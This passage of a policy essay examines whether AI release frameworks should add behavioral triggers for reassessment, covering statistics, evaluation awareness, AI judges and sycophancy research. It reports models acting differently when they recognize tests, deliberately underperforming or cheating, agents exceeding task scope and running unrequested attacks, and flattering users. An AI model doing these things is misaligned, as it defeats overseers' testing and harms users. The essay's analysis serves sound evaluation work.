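Here n is the number of questions for each version, p is the old rate and q is the new one. The value of z₁ sets the false-alarm rate, and z₂ sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real change. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, and the test needs about 1,140 independent questions per version. Raising the power to 95%, so that the test misses one real change in 20 instead of one in five, takes about 1,880.

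The questions must be independent. Kaplan found that similar answers to reworded questions could triple the variance of a comparison, and the developer would then need about 3,400 answers. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, accounts for this by treating each group of related questions as a unit.

Detecting a change in rare behavior takes far more runs. In the earlier example of an agent whose unauthorized attempts rise from 1 to 5 in 100,000 tasks, the same formula gives almost 300,000 tasks per version. No ordinary release gate would include that many, so a developer must look for situations that provoke the behavior more often or rely on monitoring after launch. Large shifts are easy to detect. About 40 runs per version would be enough for a jump like the one AISI found, from 6.3% to 29.2%.

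A developer will also want to test more than one trait. If it tests 20, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a harmless update will set off one false alarm on average. The trigger would fire on most updates, and staff would learn to ignore it. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 20, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. This stricter threshold raises the number of questions needed to about 2,170 per trait, or 43,400 in total for each version.

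Asking both versions the same questions helps a great deal. Some questions tempt almost any model to bluff, and others tempt none. When both versions face the same ones, much of that variation cancels out:

**variance of the difference = variance of old + variance of new − 2 × covariance**

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing because it adds statistical power without extra questions. The benefit depends on how closely the two versions' answers agree, and the table assumes a correlation of 0.5.

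| Test for a rise from 2% to 4% | Different questions for each version | Same questions for both |
|---|---|---|
| One trait | 1,140 | 600 |
| Each of 20 traits, after correction | 2,170 | 1,140 |

The developer can also use fewer questions by testing all 20 traits at the uncorrected significance level, then using fresh questions to retest any trait that raises an alarm. If each stage has 90% power, both stages detect a real change about 81% of the time, and the retest confirms a false alarm in about one of every 20 harmless updates. With unpaired questions, this takes around 32,000 questions per version, a quarter fewer than the simple correction.

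With enough questions, though, a test can detect shifts too small to matter, so the trigger should depend on a margin as well as on statistical significance. The trigger fires if the whole confidence interval for the shift lies beyond the margin, and the update passes if the whole interval lies within it. If the interval straddles the margin, the developer tests the model on more questions. In the earlier example of a coding agent, the margin was half a percentage point on 2,000 tasks, and chance alone would produce a larger shift about 2% of the time.

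### Models that recognize the test

Asking more questions reduces random error, but it doesn't help if the model behaves differently because it knows it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. They had each model classify 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each company's family of closed models, the newest did best.

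Li and colleagues note that a model may behave well in a behavior test because someone is watching, or badly because it has realized that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. AISI could not rule out the second explanation for GPT-6 Astra's attacks.

Comparing two versions on the same test doesn't avoid this problem if the update changes how often the model recognizes tests. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in 4% of tasks normally and in 1% when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 20% of test tasks as tests, the measured rate is 3.4%. If it recognizes 80%, the measured rate is 1.6%. The developer would think the update had roughly halved the problem, although the rate in normal use would still be 4%.

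It is less clear how often models act on such recognition. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarizes studies that point to a small effect. In one, only five of 25 models differed in compliance by more than 1% depending on whether they seemed to be observed. In another, models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Kaplan's results are similarly reassuring. His questions looked very much like tests, but drift was no smaller on the most test-like ones. However, he did not study a model that hides its drift on purpose. He also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

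A developer can reduce the problem by drawing test questions from real use and reading the model's internal activity. It should also check whether the new version recognizes tests more often than the old one. If so, a better score shouldn't count as an improvement without other evidence.

### Judges that make mistakes

A set of 43,400 answers is too many for people to read, so developers use AI models as judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists some of these judges' systematic errors, including sensitivity to the wording of instructions and the order of the answers. Kaplan argues that these errors mostly don't matter for measuring drift, because the same judge rates both versions and its biases cancel.

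That is true only in part. If the judge makes the same kinds of error on both versions, an unchanged model will read as unchanged. But a real change will look smaller than it is:

**measured change = true change × (share of bad answers caught − share of good answers wrongly flagged)**

If a judge catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, a rise in bad answers from 2% to 4% appears as a rise in flagged answers from 6.5% to 8%. Detecting it takes about 4,690 questions per version, instead of 1,140 with a perfect judge, unless pairing recovers some of the lost precision. Kaplan found that a better judge would add little precision, but the traits he studied had fairly high rates of bad answers. When bad answers are rare, wrongly flagged good answers can easily outnumber them, which makes a better judge worthwhile.

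The judge may also make different errors on the two versions. Suppose flattery rises from 10% to 14% of answers but becomes subtler, so the judge detects 80% of it in the old version and only 50% in the new one. Measured flattery then falls from 8% to 7%, and the increase doesn't set off the trigger.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this kind of reversal in real data. In it, AI judges graded two models' answers to biology questions. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, one judge scored 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers but 0.09 on Gemma 3's. When Fiedler corrected both models' results using error rates from just one of them, a comparison confidently identified the wrong model as more accurate. Two versions of the same model should be more alike than these two models were, but a change in tone is the kind of update that might confuse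 a judge grading flattery.

The remedy is to have people label a sample of answers from both versions. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) provides a test that uses a small labeled set to estimate how often the judge is right and wrong, then keeps false alarms at the chosen rate. Fiedler's result suggests that the developer needs a new labeled sample for each version whose style has changed, which makes testing more expensive.

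### Tests that are too narrow

A test that covers the wrong situations can produce a misleading result even if the model is honest and the judge is accurate. Blandfort and Pawar had AI models write stand-in scenarios for nine behavioral evaluations, then checked whether a model's behavior in them predicted where it would misbehave in the originals. The average correlation was only 0.14, and it was no higher when the scenario writer had seen the original questions. The exception was a set of tests for misaligned agents, where the correlation reached 0.56.

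Asking the model how it will behave is no substitute for measuring what it does. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with its actual behavior, and they tended to understate harmful conduct.

These results concern differences between situations, not between versions, so stand-in scenarios might still reveal a shift from one version to the next. But they make it risky to infer good behavior in one setting from a clean result in another, as with the model that looked aligned only in chat. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a permanent set of requests and a fresh one. The permanent set allows comparisons over time, and the fresh one may catch problems nobody anticipated when writing the permanent set.

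### Capability tests fail too

Capability tests share many of these weaknesses, so they are little reason to avoid behavioral triggers in favor of capability ones. Capability tests need large samples too. By the same formula, detecting a rise in success on simulated cyberattacks from 41% to 44% would take about 4,260 tasks per version, which is more than it takes to detect a doubling of bluffing from 2% to 4%. AISI compared models on its simulated company network with about a dozen runs each, enough to detect only very large gains. AI judges can also give misleading results on capability tests, and Fiedler's reversed result came from a knowledge test.

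Capability tests also depend on elicitation. Li and colleagues found this when measuring models' ability to recognize tests, which is itself a capability. Earlier researchers had chosen a set of questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used it for every model. Choosing questions separately for each model raised measured AUROC by up to 0.08. If a gain of that size appeared between two versions, it could be mistaken for progress when only the questions had improved.

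A model may also underperform deliberately. Li and colleagues list this as a threat to capability tests, along with cheating, in which a model uses its knowledge that it is being tested to score higher than it deserves.

Errors in capability tests, however, mostly make a model look less capable than it is. Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance both do this, and little besides cheating does the opposite. A developer can allow for underestimates with early alert thresholds like Google's. Behavior tests can make a model look either better or worse behaved than it is, so a safety margin in one direction isn't enough.

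An alarm from a capability test therefore usually needs less confirmation than one from a behavior test. After a behavioral alarm, a developer should repeat the test with fresh questions, more realistic settings and some human grading before beginning weeks of reassessment. This check should take days if the behavior is common enough to measure and the shift is at least several points.

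## How serious is the harm, and what would wider triggers cost?

After confirming that a model's behavior has shifted, a developer must still decide whether the shift is bad enough to justify weeks of reassessment. That depends on how much harm the behavior does, who judges that harm, and what else the assessors could do with their time. Sycophancy is a useful test case because several research teams have tested its effects on people in randomized experiments.

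### What flattery does to people's judgment

A sycophantic model can make people surer of themselves when they are in the wrong, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Across 11,587 prompts, the 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, who received AI advice that either endorsed or disapproved of their side of a conflict. In two of the experiments, participants imagined a dilemma in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the effect of the endorsing replies compared with the disapproving ones.

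| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, but they didn't disappear. The reply's tone and supposed author didn't significantly change the effects. Participants also rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality.

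These experiments measured people's intentions after one session, and they had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. They show that an approving AI and a disapproving one lead people to different conclusions, but not whether the approving one leaves people worse off than no AI at all.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else, after first stating which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers randomly assigned them a standard chatbot, a more sycophantic one or none. Even the standard chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't. Compared with no chatbot, though, it brought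 the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, and it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82.3% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think its advice contained enough useful information to outweigh the sycophancy.

This weakens the claim that ordinary sycophancy does great damage. But the relevant comparison for a release decision is between the new version and the old one. The more sycophantic chatbot moderated people's choices less than the standard one did, although it didn't make those choices more extreme than having no AI. An update with the same effect could remove some of the benefit of asking a chatbot without making it worse than not asking.

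Effects may also build up over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week trial with 1,364 people. People in three groups discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, while a fourth group was given no AI. Those with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at an average of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, a small difference (0.20 standard deviations). If you picked one person from each of these two groups at random, the one with the sycophantic AI would be less satisfied about 56% of the time. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

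In another experiment, with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users blamed the other person in a conflict no more after one conversation with a sycophantic AI than after one with a neutral AI. So some of the difference Cheng and colleagues measured may have come from the disapproving AI, which made people reconsider.

The evidence on politics is similarly mixed. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. They concluded that people's preference for sycophantic chatbots may make their views more extreme. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect on attitudes in these experiments, and that the only models that sometimes had an effect were those deliberately made sycophantic or the opposite.

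The experiments suggest that sycophancy does modest harm to the average user. They provide little evidence about people in a crisis, because researchers can't ethically expose such people to a chatbot that might make things worse. Cheng and colleagues chose low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing anyone.

### Users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, and 0.15% show signs of emotional dependence on the chatbot. It called the estimates rough and said that the categories overlap. With 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. By February 2026, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, according to Conlon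 and Schwardmann, so if the shares stayed the same, the numbers would have risen to about 630,000, 1.35 million and 1.35 million.

These figures show how many people are exposed to the model's behavior when they are vulnerable, not how many it has harmed. Many of them would have been unwell without ChatGPT, and some may have received good advice from it. OpenAI also said that an update had led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its own standards. That reduction measures what the model wrote and is not direct evidence of what happened to the people who read it.

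Individual accounts are more alarming but harder to interpret. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects press reports about ChatGPT, including a *New York Times* account of a man whom the chatbot told to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medicine. A transcript can establish what the chatbot wrote, but not what the man would have done otherwise or whether a particular update made the difference.

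Lawsuits have not settled the question of cause either. Cheng and colleagues cite a CNN report from August 2025 on a lawsuit against OpenAI over a teenager's suicide. In an earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, ruling that they could succeed if she proved the facts she alleged. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

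Deciding on a trigger requires knowing how much an update changes the rate of harm, which even a verdict about one person and one product would not show. Developers could find out more than anyone else. They often give a new version to a small share of users first, so they could compare signs of crisis among those users with signs among similar users who still have the old version. They would have to stop the rollout quickly if the new version did worse, and they would still miss very rare harms.

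### Should a framework for catastrophes cover smaller harms?

Defenders of capability triggers can accept that flattery harms some people and still think a frontier framework is the wrong place to deal with it. They can argue that such frameworks are meant for catastrophes, and that the few people who can assess weapons risks shouldn't spend their time checking conversations about business plans for flattery. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn also argued that manipulation is more ambiguous than help with weapons or hacking, and harder to test for before launch.

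One reply is that small harms can add up to a large one. About 1.2 million people who use ChatGPT each week show signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, which comes to about 62 million encounters a year if each person is counted once per week. If an update caused one additional death in about every 31,000 of those encounters, the total would reach 2,000 a year. An experiment with a few thousand participants could neither detect nor rule out an effect that rare. There is no evidence that any update has come close to that rate, and defenders can fairly say that a possibility no one can measure is a poor basis for assigning scarce experts. But the two kinds of work mostly need different experts. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts on its October 2025 update, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and few of them would otherwise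 have been testing models for bioweapons risks. The two kinds of work compete more for managers' attention and time before launch than for specialists.

Another reply is that the harm may be hard to reverse. Zvi thinks OpenAI left persuasion out of its framework mainly because the framework requires a harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he argues that a sufficiently persuasive AI could convince people not to undo the damage. That is a good reason to track persuasion as a capability, but a weaker reason to reassess every flattering update, because OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days. Subtler flattery could last much longer, though. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution also told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion may be especially dangerous for children and people who know little about AI.

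The best reply is that some behavioral failures belong in the same category as the harms frontier frameworks cover. An agent that ignores the limits of its task might delete a folder or break into another company's network, depending on its skills and access. OpenAI's models have already broken into Hugging Face's network, and GPT-6 Astra completed simulated supply chain attacks without being asked to. A real supply chain attack could cause enormous damage even if no user intended harm.

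Defenders could correctly respond that these agents were dangerous because they were capable, but measuring capability doesn't distinguish between two versions that both have the necessary skills. Someone who cares only about catastrophes therefore has reason to support a behavioral trigger for scope violations, deception of overseers and resistance to control in highly capable models, and can consistently oppose one for flattery.

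### Who decides which direction is worse?

People often disagree about which changes are harmful, which makes it hard to compare their severity. A drop in refusals, for example, could mean more help for attackers or for people with legitimate questions. A developer can distinguish the two by measuring how often the model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers legitimate ones. But somebody still has to decide whether borderline requests, such as a novelist's request for realistic details of a poisoning, count as harmful.

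Persona is harder to judge because a change that looks like an improvement in a test can hurt people who liked the old version. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, some users attached to it protested and mourned it. A cooler replacement would score better on a sycophancy test, which wouldn't measure their distress. The three-week trial suggests how such attachment develops. Users of the sycophantic AI felt more understood by it over time, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

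Their distress means that taking a persona away can itself cause harm, but it doesn't prove that the old persona was good for them, because people can also miss something that was making them dependent. A developer can reduce the harm of removal by announcing the change early and keeping both versions available for a time, which would help attached users more than reassessing the new model.

Developers could leave the choice to users. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled AIs, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Dismissing this preference entirely would be patronizing. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who found ChatGPT's validation supportive during difficult times and others who felt that constant praise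 made its feedback meaningless.

But some users prefer flattering AI because they mistake it for impartial. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues frequently described the flattering AI as objective or fair, so they hadn't knowingly chosen flattery. Users also don't always want more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. Letting users choose among honestly labeled personalities would respect their preferences, although many people would presumably never change the default.

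Giving the decision to a regulator raises other problems. A rule about how agreeable a chatbot may be would come close to a rule about what it may say, and officials could use it to favor opinions they liked. It could also make products more alike, since the safest choice for every company would be the same bland tone. In the United States, such a rule could be challenged on free-speech grounds. The judge in the Garcia case declined, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech, and the case settled without resolving the question.

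A trigger can avoid most of this by requiring a developer to examine a change without prescribing the result. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require behavioral audits before release. If the developer has to publish the results alongside its description of how the model should behave, outsiders can criticize both. This is less intrusive than a legal limit on flattery, but it isn't neutral, because choosing what to audit implies that some traits are suspect.

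Leaving everything to developers also draws political opposition. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act objected when the third draft of the EU's Code made it voluntary to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They saw the lack of any obligation to assess these risks as the greater danger.

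### What more assessments would cost

Developers rarely publish how much money or staff an assessment requires, so the time it takes is the easiest to estimate. OpenAI's releases from September to November 2026 show how quickly this time adds up.

| Release | Models | Would a capability trigger require a full assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Yes |
| October 7 | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Only if OpenAI counted them as frontier models or found a large capability gain |
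| Later in October | GPT-6.1 Terra | Only under the same conditions |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Yes, at least for GPT-6.2 Astra |

If each of the four launches had required the 20 business days that the EU's Code suggests for most evaluations, one team assessing them one at a time would have needed 80 business days, but the three months contained only 65 weekdays. Assessing all six models separately would have taken 120 business days. The count also excludes system prompt changes and any updates that OpenAI didn't announce.

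A behavioral trigger would add less work than these totals suggest, because two of the launches would have needed a full assessment anyway. At most, it would have added assessments for the two October launches, or 40 business days of work. It would have added less if those models' behavior had barely changed, or if one assessment could have covered several related models. However, users might have had to wait about four more weeks for the October models.

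Computation is a minor cost for chat tests and a larger one for agents. In the earlier example, testing 20 traits thoroughly took about 43,400 answers per version. If each answer runs to 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the answers would cost about $1,100 at an invented price of $25 per million tokens. Detecting a rise in an agent's unauthorized attempts from 1 to 5 in 100,000 would take almost 300,000 tasks per version, or almost $300,000 at an invented price of $1 per task. Neither total includes paying the people who design the tests and investigate the results.

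Companies have objected to periodic reports in particular. In February 2025, Microsoft's German subsidiary sent Germany's economics ministry a paper on the EU's Code, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*. It complained that the six-monthly assessments in that draft were "not risk-based" and would divert safety engineers and researchers into producing redundant documents. Germany's lobbying register records the submission in its entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). Twelve European digital associations called the reporting duties in the next draft too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

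Microsoft has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but its point about fixed dates is sound. When staff have to report on a model that hasn't changed, they have less time to spend on one that has. The final Code's exception for unchanged models partly addresses this objection.

The objection is also weaker against behavioral triggers than it first appears. Microsoft proposed that developers update their reports after "major shifts in a model's risk profile". A large rise in scope violations would be a major shift in a capable agent's risk profile, so Microsoft's standard could require a reassessment when behavior changes. The standard clearly rules out reassessing a model because its tone has changed slightly, and the tiered procedure described earlier would avoid that reassessment too.

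### How either trigger could backfire

A broad trigger can delay the updates that make a model safer. OpenAI's October 2025 update was a change in behavior, and heise online's *ChatGPT* stresses that it was not an entirely new model. If 5% of the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm each week were getting responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards, that would be 60,000 people a week. A fix that removed 65% of those responses would spare 39,000 people each week, so a four-week reassessment would leave about 156,000 more people with a poor response. The 5% is invented, but the example shows why a rule shouldn't treat every large change in behavior as equally suspect.

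The same rule could hinder an emergency response. If it covered system prompts, it would have stopped OpenAI from using one to limit GPT-4o's sycophancy before the company could restore the previous version.

Regulators could exempt safety fixes, or let developers release them first and assess them afterward. Developers would then have a reason to call any update a safety fix, and a real fix can have side effects, such as making a model refuse harmless questions about grief. A developer claiming the exemption should therefore at least have to publish narrow tests of what it changed. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* did something like this, introducing tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with users who may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI built the tests from difficult cases and warned that the error rates did not represent ordinary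 use.

A narrow trigger gives developers an incentive to describe a large change as a small one, because doing so can save weeks. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and said that it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful new models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the company's updated framework overall but criticized the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models.

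Basing the trigger on measured changes rather than on a model's name or label would reduce this problem. But the developer would still choose the tests, so regulators or outside evaluators might need to define a minimum set that every update must undergo.

Expensive assessments might also lead developers to release fewer, larger updates. Users would then face fewer surprises, and assessors would have more time for each release. But the more changes a developer puts into one release, the harder it is to find which one caused a problem. It is also harder to predict how the changes will interact, as with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.
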